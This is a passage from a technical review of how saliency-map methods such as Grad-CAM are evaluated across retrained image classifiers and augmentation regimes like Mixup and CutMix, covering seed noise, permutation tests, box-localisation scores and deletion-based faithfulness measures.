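Giving every network the same initial weights, as Dorneles and colleagues did, can remove some of the seed noise. Woerl and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 and input gradients, and found a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.694 when the initial weights varied and 0.830 when they were fixed. Noise variance relative to the signal is $1/\mathrm{SNR}^2$, so fixing the initial weights reduced it by only about 30 per cent, from 2.08 to 1.45. The remaining noise comes from the other random choices in training, such as which pictures share a batch. Some of the apparent gain may also be spurious, because part of what the networks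 then have in common comes only from their shared starting point.

The noise also depends on the network's design. In small networks trained on pictures of clothing, wider layers reduced it, while extra layers and nonlinear steps such as ReLU increased it. A noise level measured on one design is therefore a poor substitute for retraining the design under study with different seeds.

### Averaging maps over runs

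The remedy that Woerl and colleagues propose is to average the maps of many copies. If the copies' deviations are independent, averaging $n$ maps divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, which is a factor of about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. Two such averages, each from its own $n$ copies, would have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

To reach 0.9, $n$ has to be at least $9/\mathrm{SNR}^2$. On Imagenette, final-layer Grad-CAM needs 2 copies of ResNet-18 or 5 of VGG19, while input gradients need 26 copies of ResNet-18. VGG19 on CIFAR-10 would need 14. Training 30 copies of a small network is feasible, since Woerl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card.

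In an augmentation study, researchers would average the baseline model's maps over several runs, do the same for the augmented model, and compare the two averages. Both models need the same number of runs, because averaging over more runs produces a cleaner map. Each average describes a training recipe and may not resemble the map from any single network trained with it. For example, if half the networks highlight a dog's head and the other half highlight its tail, the average highlights both at half strength.

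### Retrained networks on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps stay similar when networks that detect pneumothorax (air around a lung) or pneumonia are retrained. For each disease, they used SSIM to compare the maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and then the maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121. The two InceptionV3s performed similarly, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia.

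They set two baselines. The low one was an SSIM of 0.5, which they chose as the midpoint between no similarity and identity. The high one came from networks trained to mark the diseased area directly, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia, each again trained twice.

| Maps compared | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained to mark the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |
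| Grad-CAM, two InceptionV3s | Below 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 0.802 |
| Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | Below 0.5 | Between 0.5 and 0.802 |
| Grad-CAM, one network, random pairs of maps | 0.435 | 0.542 |
| XRAI, two InceptionV3s | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| XRAI, one network, random pairs of maps | 0.631 | 0.646 |

Grad-CAM failed both baselines for pneumothorax and passed only the lower one for pneumonia. But 0.5 has no special meaning for SSIM. A better reference is the similarity of randomly paired maps from one trained network, a version of the shuffled-image floor that Arun and colleagues computed for a different test. For pneumonia, even random pairs of Grad-CAM maps score 0.542, so a score above 0.5 means little. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM maps of the same X-ray from retrained networks score less than 0.07 above the floor. XRAI, which builds its maps from whole regions of the picture,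 had the highest scores for retrained networks, but its 0.643 for pneumothorax is almost exactly the score for random pairs.

The U-Net's high baseline of 0.976 is a slightly unfair comparison for the maps. Both copies of the U-Net learned to reproduce the same marked outlines, and a pneumothorax covers so little of an X-ray that much of the score may come from empty background.

All the classifiers started from ImageNet weights, and only the final layer was new, so training from scratch would probably have produced larger differences. However, the final grid was only 10 × 10, which may have inflated the differences. Arun and colleagues point out that a change in one cell can alter a large part of the enlarged map. The study compared only one pair of InceptionV3s for each disease. Its code page, QTIM-Lab's *Assessing Saliency Maps*, describes a sample of 100 X-rays per dataset for these comparisons.

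*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that, of the methods tested, Grad-CAM produced the most similar maps across the two network designs, as measured by Spearman correlation on the pneumonia X-rays.

### Telling two networks apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured the effect of retraining in an unusual way. They took the maps of two networks, $a$ and $b$, and trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to guess which network each map came from. If its accuracy is $M_{ab}$, the separability of the two networks is

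$$S_{ab} = 2\,\lvert M_{ab} - 0.5 \rvert$$

and consistency is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs. An accuracy of 50 per cent is pure guessing and gives a consistency of 100 per cent, while perfect accuracy gives 0.

Their headline figures are about 33 per cent for deep networks and 94 per cent for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, but the two come from different tasks. The 33 per cent is for DenseNet-121 detecting fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, with only the seed changed, and the 94 per cent is for a support vector machine on MNIST digits. Single neural networks scored between 0 and 7 per cent on MNIST, so the gap on the same task is larger than the headline figures suggest. This gap is expected, because training a support vector machine has essentially one best solution, so the order of the data should hardly matter.

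All of these figures come from SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by removing pixels in many combinations. With integrated gradients, the X-ray networks' consistency fell to 17 per cent. Watson and colleagues did not test class activation maps.

Consistency in this sense depends on whether all of a network's maps share a feature that distinguishes them from another network's, not on how similar the two sets of maps are. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter in one corner, the logistic regression could identify every map, giving a consistency of 0, even if each pair of maps correlated at 0.99. If the two networks' maps instead differed on every picture but in no regular way, the regression would do no better than chance.

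Arun and colleagues' figures for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, also suggest that a network's maps share features specific to that network. For pneumothorax, two networks' maps of the same X-ray had an SSIM of 0.176, compared with 0.314 for random pairs of maps from a single network.

Watson and colleagues trained four small networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, and could separate the maps of every pair with 97.3 to 97.9 per cent accuracy. Separating a CutMix model's maps from a baseline's with 97 per cent accuracy would therefore not prove that CutMix had changed the maps.

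### Different training pictures and recent seed checks

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, changed the training data as well. They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time, so any two networks shared three quarters of their training pictures. They then compared maps of pictures that one network had trained on and the other had not. The distance between two maps was 1 minus the absolute value of their Spearman correlation, and the first of their two scores, mean generalisability, is

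$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{average distance}}$$

over pictures that both networks classify correctly. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM scored 0.72 and plain input gradients 0.45. With these definitions the score can't be lower than 0.5, so the published numbers are better for ranking methods than for working out correlations. The ranking agrees with that of Woerl and colleagues.

The second score, relative consistency, measures how well the distance between two maps separates pictures that both networks get right from those that only one gets right. It runs from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM scored 0.64 and plain gradients scored 0.15, so a large distance between two networks' Grad-CAM maps is some evidence that their predictions differ. If each map explains its own network's prediction, part of this link may arise because the maps explain different classes when the networks disagree.

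Fel and colleagues also found that training can change how repeatable maps are. The relative consistency of plain gradients rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for networks built so that the output can never change faster than the input. An augmentation might also make maps more or less variable between runs.

More recent papers often test the effect of the seed, but usually on a summary score. Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100 with five seeds. They ranked attribution methods by how much the maps for a picture's top two classes overlap, and the ranking was the same for every seed. They did not compare one seed's maps with another's. Chou used three seeds, as did Kibria and Lafond, and both papers also compared summary scores. These scores can stay stable while the maps change, which makes them easier to test, but they don't show where the maps changed.

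### A permutation test over models

A test that uses the pictures as its sample, like Kibria and Lafond's, will nearly always find a difference, because any two networks have different maps. To test the effect of augmentation, the sample has to consist of trained networks:

1. Train $n$ networks under each regime, with a different seed for each and the same number of weight updates.
2. For every pair of networks, average the similarity of their maps over the test pictures. This leaves one number per pair.
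3. Average these numbers over pairs from the same regime and over pairs from different regimes, and subtract: $T = \bar{s}_{\text{within}} - \bar{s}_{\text{between}}$.
4. Reassign the regime labels to the networks in every possible way, keeping the group sizes, and recompute $T$ each time. The p-value is the share of these splits, including the real one, in which $T$ is at least as large as it really was.

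If augmentation has no effect, the labels are arbitrary and the real split is no more likely than any other to give the largest $T$.

The number of splits limits how small the p-value can be. Six networks can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, but swapping the labels leaves $T$ unchanged, so only 10 splits are distinct.

| Runs per regime | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
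|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

With three runs per regime, the usual number in this literature, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. With one baseline run and three augmented runs, there are only four ways to split the runs, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.25. A study of seven augmentations that divides the 5 per cent level by seven needs p-values below 0.0071. This requires at least six runs per regime, since five are slightly too few.

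The same similarities can be used to measure the size of the effect, which a p-value doesn't measure. Suppose the average Pearson correlation is 0.60 for pairs of baselines, 0.61 for pairs of augmented models, and 0.54 for mixed pairs. The mixed pairs are 0.46 below a perfect correlation of 1, but two runs of the same regime are also about 0.395 below it, so augmentation accounts for only about 0.065 of the 0.46.

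One can also estimate how similar the two regimes' maps would be without seed noise. If each map is a pattern typical of its regime plus independent noise, the correlation between the two patterns is about

$$\frac{r_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{baseline}}\; r_{\text{augmented}}}} = \frac{0.54}{\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.61}} \approx 0.89$$

Noise would make two nearly identical patterns look only moderately alike.

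The two within-regime figures should be reported separately, because $T$ is also sensitive to a change in variability. Suppose both regimes have the same underlying pattern, but baselines correlate at 0.8 with each other and augmented models at only 0.4. Mixed pairs would then correlate at about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.4} = 0.57$, below the within-regime average of 0.6. The test could detect a real effect of augmentation here, but it would be an effect on how much the maps vary between runs, not on what they typically highlight.

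### Seed differences can be real

Grad-CAM produces the same map every time for a given network and image, so differences between seeds are not measurement noise. Where the logit is the average of the map's cells, two networks whose maps peak in different places get their logits from different parts of the final grid.

The copies may also have learned different cues. After viewing many copies' maps in sequence, Woerl and colleagues concluded that the variation came partly from networks focusing on different features of a class and partly from background noise. Watson and colleagues found that the quality scores of their SHAP and integrated-gradient maps correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3), and inferred that the inconsistency came entirely from the networks.

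The weak correlation isn't enough to support that inference, because it could also come from noise in the attribution methods. They also give more direct evidence from comparing the internal activations of small MNIST networks trained with different seeds, using a method that ignores the order of channels. The last layers were very similar, but the middle layers were not. So the networks computed similar outputs in different ways, although this doesn't show which parts of a picture each one needs.

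Whether seed differences count as noise depends on the question. A hospital checking a single X-ray classifier before using it needs to know what that network relies on, and an average of the maps from 30 other networks could hide a fault. When studying how CutMix affects networks in general, the peculiarities of one run are noise.

An augmentation could also change how often networks learn a particular cue. Suppose nine of ten baseline networks highlight a dog's face and one highlights its legs, while five of ten networks trained with Cutout highlight the face and five the legs. The averaged maps would suggest that Cutout makes each network use more of the dog, even though each still relies on one part. Checking the maps from individual runs alongside the average would reveal this.

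## Scoring each model's maps against marked objects and by deletion

Comparing two models' maps directly can show that they differ, but not which is better. Researchers can instead score each model's maps against an outside standard and compare the scores. The usual standards are hand-drawn boxes around the objects and the change in the model's output when parts of the picture are blanked out.

### Box accuracy for CutMix and SaliencyMix

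Yun and colleagues wanted CutMix to make networks use whole objects instead of a few distinctive parts. They tested this with weakly supervised object localisation, which derives a bounding box from a thresholded class activation map. Three later papers on new kinds of mixing ran similar tests: *AutoMix* (2021), *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* (2021) and *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (2024). The table gives the percentage of images with a correct box.

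| Source | Pictures and network | Plain training | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | CUB birds, VGG | 37.12 | 41.73 | 52.53 |
| Yun and colleagues | CUB birds, ResNet-50 | 49.41 | 49.30 | 54.81 |
| Yun and colleagues | ImageNet, VGG | 42.73 | 42.54 | 43.45 |
| Yun and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 46.30 | 45.84 | 47.25 |
| *AutoMix* | CUB birds, ResNet-18 | 49.91 | 48.62 | 51.85 |
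| *AutoMix* | CUB birds, ResNeXt-50 | 53.38 | 50.27 | 57.16 |
| *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* | CUB birds, ResNet-50 | 63.0 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* | ImageNet | 54.36 | 55.07 | 54.91 |

The papers use different rules for how closely a box has to match, so only scores in the same row are comparable. CutMix usually beats plain training on birds, sometimes by a lot, but on ImageNet its lead is never more than a point.

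Even that small lead may have little to do with the maps. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that the usual accuracy measure counts a picture only if the network both names the class and places the box correctly. CutMix raised ResNet-50's classification accuracy on ImageNet from 76.32 to 78.60 per cent. If the networks in the localisation test had these same accuracies, the share of correctly classified pictures with a correct box was 60.7 per cent (46.30/76.32) for plain training and 60.1 per cent for CutMix, and better classification would explain the whole gain.

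Choe and colleagues removed this problem by making every map for the true class. They also gave each training method 30 attempts to find good settings, and chose the settings using the same small set of marked pictures. Averaged over three network designs, CutMix scored 0.2 points below plain training on ImageNet, 1.0 below on CUB and 0.4 below on OpenImages. A fixed blob in the centre of every ImageNet picture, made without a network, scored 48.9, compared with 62.4 for plain training.

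Uddin and colleagues report no box accuracy for SaliencyMix, only example maps and object-detection scores.

### The share of a map inside the box

A thresholded box ignores the values inside the outline, so a map with a wide outline can still produce a good box. This can favour mixed-sample augmentation. In examples from Won and colleagues, the augmented models' maps covered wider regions and had more attribution on both the object and the background.

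They therefore used the energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of the map's total that lies inside the marked box $B$:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}}$$

The Grad-CAM map from the worked example had the values 1.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. If the box covered only the top left cell, the score would be 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. Doubling every value leaves the score unchanged, so a difference in scale between two models does not affect it.

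The test used 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures whose boxes covered 10 to 50 per cent of the area. A flat map would score the box's share of the picture, so the chance score is between 0.1 and 0.5.

Won and colleagues compared six ResNet-50 networks, using weights that the inventors of each augmentation had released. One regime was RecursiveMix, a version of CutMix that pastes in pictures that are already mixed. They made maps with five attribution methods:

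- Grad-CAM;
- IBA, which adds noise to internal features to find the ones the prediction needs;
- SmoothGrad;
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one;
- guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network.

The last column is recalculated from their scores.

| Regime | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Average of all five | Average without guided backpropagation |
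|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.549 | 0.651 | 0.559 | 0.536 |
| Mixup | 0.530 | 0.403 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| CutMix | 0.521 | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| SaliencyMix | 0.520 | 0.362 | 0.476 | 0.505 |
| RecursiveMix | 0.569 | 0.532 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| PixMix | 0.462 | 0.658 | 0.524 | 0.491 |

The baseline has the highest average, although it is the least accurate of the six classifiers. But without guided backpropagation in the average, the baseline's lead over SaliencyMix shrinks from 0.083 to 0.031, and its lead over RecursiveMix almost disappears.

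For Grad-CAM alone, RecursiveMix beats the baseline. PixMix has the lowest score even though it doesn't mix labels, so label mixing can't be the only thing that moves Grad-CAM maps off the object.

A second measure, the effective heat ratio, applies many thresholds and divides the attribution inside the box by the number of pixels above each threshold. The baseline again has the highest average, but the averages span a narrower range, from 0.285 to 0.326. Mixup's average of 0.308 may be too high, because its integrated gradients score is printed as 0.272, the same as its SmoothGrad score, while the other five models score between 0.173 and 0.188 with integrated gradients.

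Each regime has only one network, so the standard errors (about 0.004 for Grad-CAM) and the p-values below 0.001 account for variation between images but not for variation between training runs with different random seeds.

A high score doesn't make a map faithful, either. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water. For a patch showing water and a patch showing a duck's feet, the relevant ratio is

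$$\frac{P(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{P(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})}$$

"Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right" proves that if water is stronger evidence for "duck" than the duck's feet are, no threshold can separate the duck from the background, even if the map gives the exact probability of "duck" for every patch. A map that correctly shows a network's reliance on water would do badly in the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest value falls on the marked object. If an augmentation lowers the score, it may have made the maps less faithful or made the network rely more on the background.

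### Deleting the least important cells first

Deletion tests measure faithfulness without marked objects. Won and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Divide the picture into small squares, 7 × 7 pixels for ImageNet and 2 × 2 for CIFAR-10.
2. Rank the squares by their average value in the attribution map.
3. Replace the squares with a constant colour one at a time, starting with the least important.
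4. Record the model's score for the class after each step, and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

If the map is faithful, the score stays high through many deletions, which gives a large area under the curve. An early fall means that the map gave low values to squares the score depended on. An older version of the test deletes the highest-valued squares first, so a faithful map should make the score fall rapidly.

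Deletion works well for comparing several attribution methods on one model. When it is used to compare models, it also measures their robustness to occlusion. Some networks keep their predictions longer no matter which squares are deleted, and augmentation can cause this directly. For example, Yun and colleagues found that Cutout and CutMix made networks much more robust to blank regions.

Won and colleagues measured occlusion robustness by deleting squares in random order, using five orders per picture. On ImageNet, the area under the score curve was 16.00 for the baseline and 27.22 for PixMix, where 100 would mean the score stayed at 1 throughout. If both models' maps were pure noise, deletion orders based on them would also be random, and PixMix's maps would appear about 11 points more faithful.

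### Inter-Model Deletion

Their correction is to subtract the random-order area. Let $f(x^{\text{map}}_i)$ be the model's score after deleting the $i$ least important squares, and $f(x^{\text{rand}}_i)$ its score after deleting $i$ random ones. With $n$ squares, Inter-Model Deletion is approximately

$$D = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x^{\text{map}}_i) - f(x^{\text{rand}}_i)\Big]$$

Each sum is the area under one curve, so $D$ is the difference between the two areas. An uninformative map scores about zero however robust the model is, and a map that ranks important squares as unimportant has a negative score.

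In addition to the ImageNet networks, Won and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. These are the averages over the five attribution methods:

| Regime | ImageNet, map order | ImageNet, random order | ImageNet, difference | CIFAR-10, map order | CIFAR-10, random order | CIFAR-10, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.14 | 16.00 | 52.13 | 57.40 | 29.87 | 27.53 |
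| Mixup | 68.45 | 18.69 | 49.76 | 44.51 | 32.36 | 12.15 |
| CutMix | 65.39 | 19.23 | 46.16 | 51.84 | 36.15 | 15.69 |
| SaliencyMix | 66.30 | 20.49 | 45.82 | 52.41 | 34.45 | 17.96 |
| RecursiveMix | 73.79 | 21.16 | 52.63 | 52.28 | 32.80 | 19.48 |
| PixMix | 76.08 | 27.22 | 48.85 | 64.14 | 39.88 | 24.26 |

The paper misprints the baseline's ImageNet average as 63.14. It should be 68.14, which is the average of the five scores in the same row and the only value that gives the published difference of 52.13. The misprint affects the paper's main example, which contrasts Mixup's 68.45 with the baseline's 63.14. The real gap is 0.31 points, about the size of its standard error.

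Correcting the average also affects the evidence that deletion scores reflect robustness. Won and colleagues report a correlation of 0.869 between the map-order and random-order areas on ImageNet. The printed averages reproduce that figure, but the corrected average lowers it to 0.75, below the roughly 0.81 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level with six models. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.512. Deletion scores are still confounded by robustness, since this follows from the procedure itself, but these correlations are weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

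After the subtraction, the correlation with the random-order area falls to −0.192 on ImageNet and −0.020 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the baseline has the highest score and Mixup the lowest. On ImageNet, RecursiveMix scores slightly higher than the baseline, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.227). For Grad-CAM alone, the baseline scores highest on both datasets, with 57.55 on ImageNet and 27.87 on CIFAR-10. CutMix scores 49.16 and 14.32.

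Won and colleagues also tested vision transformers trained with TokenMixup, which mixes the network's internal patches. The horizontal version takes patches from two pictures, and the vertical version takes them from earlier layers for the same picture.

| Regime | Inter-Model Deletion, Grad-CAM | Inter-Model Deletion, average of four methods | Pointing game, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.73 | 34.30 | 0.501 |
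| Horizontal | 25.33 | 32.24 | 0.420 |
| Vertical | 32.21 | 33.51 | 0.460 |
| Both | 24.23 | 31.20 | 0.415 |

Horizontal mixing lowered Grad-CAM's deletion score by 8.4 points, but the average of the other three methods hardly changed (34.48 before and 34.54 after). The problem may therefore be specific to Grad-CAM. The comparison is also uneven because the mixed models had 30 more epochs of fine-tuning than the baseline, and there was no control with the same extra training but no mixing.

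### What the subtraction leaves behind

A correlation near zero across six models can't show that the subtraction has removed the effect of robustness, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.192 runs from about −0.87 to 0.73.

Subtraction may also penalise robust models. If a model already keeps much of its score under random deletion, even a perfect map has less room to improve on it. The baseline's random-order area on ImageNet is 16.00, which leaves at most 84 points to gain, while PixMix's 27.22 leaves only 73. Another possible correction is to divide each model's gain by the room it had. The result is the percentage of the available gain that its maps achieved:

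| Regime | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62 | 39 |
| Mixup | 61 | 18 |
| CutMix | 57 | 25 |
| SaliencyMix | 58 | 27 |
| RecursiveMix | 67 | 29 |
| PixMix | 67 | 40 |

PixMix moves from fourth to first on ImageNet and from second to first on CIFAR-10. This correction is also rough, because no model can keep a score of 1 until the whole picture is blank. But PixMix's apparent loss of faithfulness depends on the method used to adjust for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the four regimes that mix labels remain well below the baseline under either correction.

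A network can also widen the gap by becoming more fragile under random deletion, without its maps becoming more faithful. Won and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs with an added objective that rewards a larger gap. The average rose from 12.15 to 18.27 for Mixup and from 15.69 to 19.14 for CutMix. They present this as a way to make explanations more faithful, but they report only the gap, so their results don't rule out greater fragility.

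### Image mixing and label mixing

Mixup blends both pictures and labels. To separate the two effects, Won and colleagues trained one model on blended pictures, each with the label of the picture that made up the larger share, and another on unblended pictures with blended labels. The first three columns of scores are for Inter-Model Deletion.

| Training | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Pointing game, Grad-CAM |
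|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.53 | 52.13 | 57.55 | 0.549 |
| Image mixing only | 18.95 | 51.11 | 58.39 | 0.542 |
| Label mixing only | 13.43 | 45.66 | 50.58 | 0.547 |
| Both (Mixup) | 12.15 | 49.76 | 56.09 | 0.530 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing labels lowers the average by 14.10 points when the images are unmixed and by 6.80 when they are mixed. Mixing images lowers it by 8.58 points with ordinary labels and by 1.28 with mixed ones. On ImageNet, mixing labels lowers the average by 6.47 points with unmixed images and by 1.35 with mixed ones, while mixing images lowers it by 1.02 points with ordinary labels but raises it by 4.10 with mixed ones. Won and colleagues conclude that mixing labels does more harm than mixing images. They suggest mixing images but not labels where explanations matter, as in medicine.

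In the pointing game, label mixing also has a larger effect than image mixing on the average of the five methods. For Grad-CAM, image mixing has the larger effect, though all four effects are small. Image mixing lowers the score by 0.007 or 0.017, and label mixing lowers it by 0.002 or 0.012.

To test the role of labels further, they trained models with label smoothing, which gives a share $\alpha$ of each label to all $C$ classes equally. More smoothing led to lower deletion scores on both datasets. But smoothing also makes a network less confident, which lowers the score even if the network uses the picture in exactly the same way. Suppose smoothing only changes each probability $p$ to

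$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

and leaves the maps alone. The constant $\alpha/C$ appears in both deletion curves and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$D' = (1-\alpha)\,D$$

Smoothing of 0.5 would then halve the score without making the maps any less faithful. The table compares this prediction with the CIFAR-10 results.

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Average, measured | Average, predicted | Grad-CAM, measured | Grad-CAM, predicted |
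|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.53 | – | 27.87 | – |
| 0.1 | 22.42 | 24.78 | 16.91 | 25.08 |
| 0.3 | 17.27 | 19.27 | 6.76 | 19.51 |
| 0.5 | 11.56 | 13.77 | 0.14 | 13.94 |

At the strongest smoothing, lower confidence could account for about 86 per cent of the fall in the average. The scores for SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation fell slightly less than predicted. But Grad-CAM's score fell almost to zero, so its ranking of the squares was no better than a random one. Lower confidence can't explain a drop that large, which is good evidence that smoothing made this network's Grad-CAM maps less faithful.

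The ImageNet results don't show the same damage. With smoothing of 0.5, Grad-CAM scored 45.37, well above the predicted 28.78.

The same reasoning applies to label mixing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the larger share of a mixed label averages 0.75, and the rest goes to the class of a random second picture. If the classes are balanced, training on unblended pictures with these labels is equivalent, on average, to label smoothing of 0.25. Lower confidence alone would reduce the baseline's 27.53 to 20.65, which is about half of the drop to the measured 13.43. The Grad-CAM score again fell much further, from 27.87 to 3.16. So label mixing probably harms Grad-CAM maps on the small CIFAR-10 network, but the evidence from ImageNet is much weaker.

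### A deletion score based on ranks

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a deletion score for comparing models. They note that when a test deletes more and more of a picture, a change in confidence alone can alter the score. Their in-domain single-deletion score instead deletes one patch at a time and uses only the order of the results.

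They divide each picture into 16 patches. For patch $m$, let $a_m$ be the sum of the attribution map inside it, and $d_m$ the fall in the logit when that patch alone is blank. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, averaged over $N$ pictures:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\big((a_1,\dots,a_{16}),\,(d_1,\dots,d_{16})\big)$$

Halving every logit halves every $d_m$ but leaves their order unchanged, so the score stays the same. A model that is equally robust to the loss of any patch has no advantage either, because the score depends only on the relative sizes of the falls.

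Ordinary deletion tests also produce pictures full of blank squares, which look unlike anything in the training set, so the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar. To address this, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune each network for 30 epochs before computing the score, with one random patch blank in half of the training pictures. The patch's position is independent of the class and so can't reveal it, whereas when a map determines which squares to delete, the outline of the blank region may show the object's shape.

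Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on whole ImageNet pictures only from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent, but raised its accuracy with the most damaging patch blanked out from 41.94 to 53.97 per cent. It also made Grad-CAM look worse, lowering its score from 0.342 to 0.236. The best attribution method for an ordinary ResNet-50, a version of integrated gradients, scored 0.255, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.797. Grad-CAM is therefore only a weak guide to which patch matters most to a ResNet-50.

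The score can also miss parts of the image that the network uses. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, deleting one of them may have little effect, and both will seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test deletes only one patch at a time.

They compared network designs and found, for example, that scores fell as ResNets became deeper, but they did not compare augmentation regimes. Using the score to compare regimes would create a new problem, because the fine-tuning blanks out patches, much as Cutout does. This could make the baseline more similar to a Cutout model, and 30 epochs of fine-tuning with ordinary labels could undo some of the effect of label mixing.

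Hesse and colleagues checked how much fine-tuning changed the maps. The mean absolute difference between ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps before and after fine-tuning was 0.047, compared with 0.193 between the maps of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Fine-tuning changed the maps less than switching architectures did, but the effect of an augmentation could be just as small. An augmentation study would therefore need to measure the difference between training regimes' maps both before and after fine-tuning.

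Five ResNet-50s fine-tuned with different seeds had almost identical scores. But fine-tuning started from pretrained weights, so we can infer little from this test about how much scores would vary between seeds if the whole network were trained from scratch.

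## Experiments where the difference between the models is known

When a network's map misses the marked object, the map may be wrong, or the network may be relying on something other than the object. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training two networks that have to rely on different parts of the same picture, then checking whether their maps differ accordingly. They can also make a change that doesn't affect the network's output and check that the map stays the same.

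### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks at random positions on scenes such as bamboo forests and bedrooms. Their BAM dataset has 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes. Every picture has two correct labels, so the same pictures can train one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the object or the scene confirmed that each network needs only its own part:

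| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

A good map should therefore be high on the dog for the object network and much lower there for the scene network. For a network $f$, let $G(f)$ be the average map value inside the object's outline, over all correctly classified pictures, with each map scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model contrast score is

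$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Two further tests use a single network. One checks that the scene network's map gives a pasted object less weight than the piece of scene it covers. The other adds a dog-like pattern, adjusted so that the logits hardly change, and checks that the map's average value where the pattern was added changes by less than 10 per cent.

| Method | Model contrast score | Less weight on the pasted object | Unchanged by the irrelevant pattern |
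|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Highest | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Grad-CAM | Close second | One of the best two | One of the best two |
| SmoothGrad | Third | Below the best two | Below the best two |
| Input gradients | Low | One of the best two | One of the best two |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input, guided backpropagation | Below SmoothGrad | Below the best two | Below the best two |

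TCAV measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as "dog", affects a class score, but it doesn't make a map. Grad-CAM is therefore the best of the mapping methods on the contrast score, and it also does well on the other two tests. Most of the other methods gave the irrelevant pattern much more weight in over 80 per cent of pictures.

The contrast score favours methods with broad, smooth maps, because maps made of scattered bright pixels have low averages inside the object. If one method's average falls from 0.6 to 0.3 between the networks and another's falls from 0.06 to 0.03, both halve, but the first has ten times the contrast. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from its coarseness.

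A second experiment is less affected by this. Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to ten. The dog becomes a less useful clue as more classes contain it, and is useless when they all do. They measured how much accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog, and correlated this with each method's contrast scores. TCAV again came first, closely followed by Grad-CAM, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog for every network.

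However, the clue lost its value abruptly. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six networks and by almost nothing in the last four. A method could get a high correlation just by separating these two groups, so the result is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM tracks small changes in importance.

### A Mixup network that highlights the wrong object

Won and colleagues trained their own networks on BAM to see how mixed-sample augmentation affects the maps. The scene network trained with Mixup was 93.79 per cent accurate, compared with 94.27 for the baseline. But in example pictures that it classified correctly, its Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on the object pasted into the scene. Won and colleagues doubt that such a map meaningfully explains the scene prediction.

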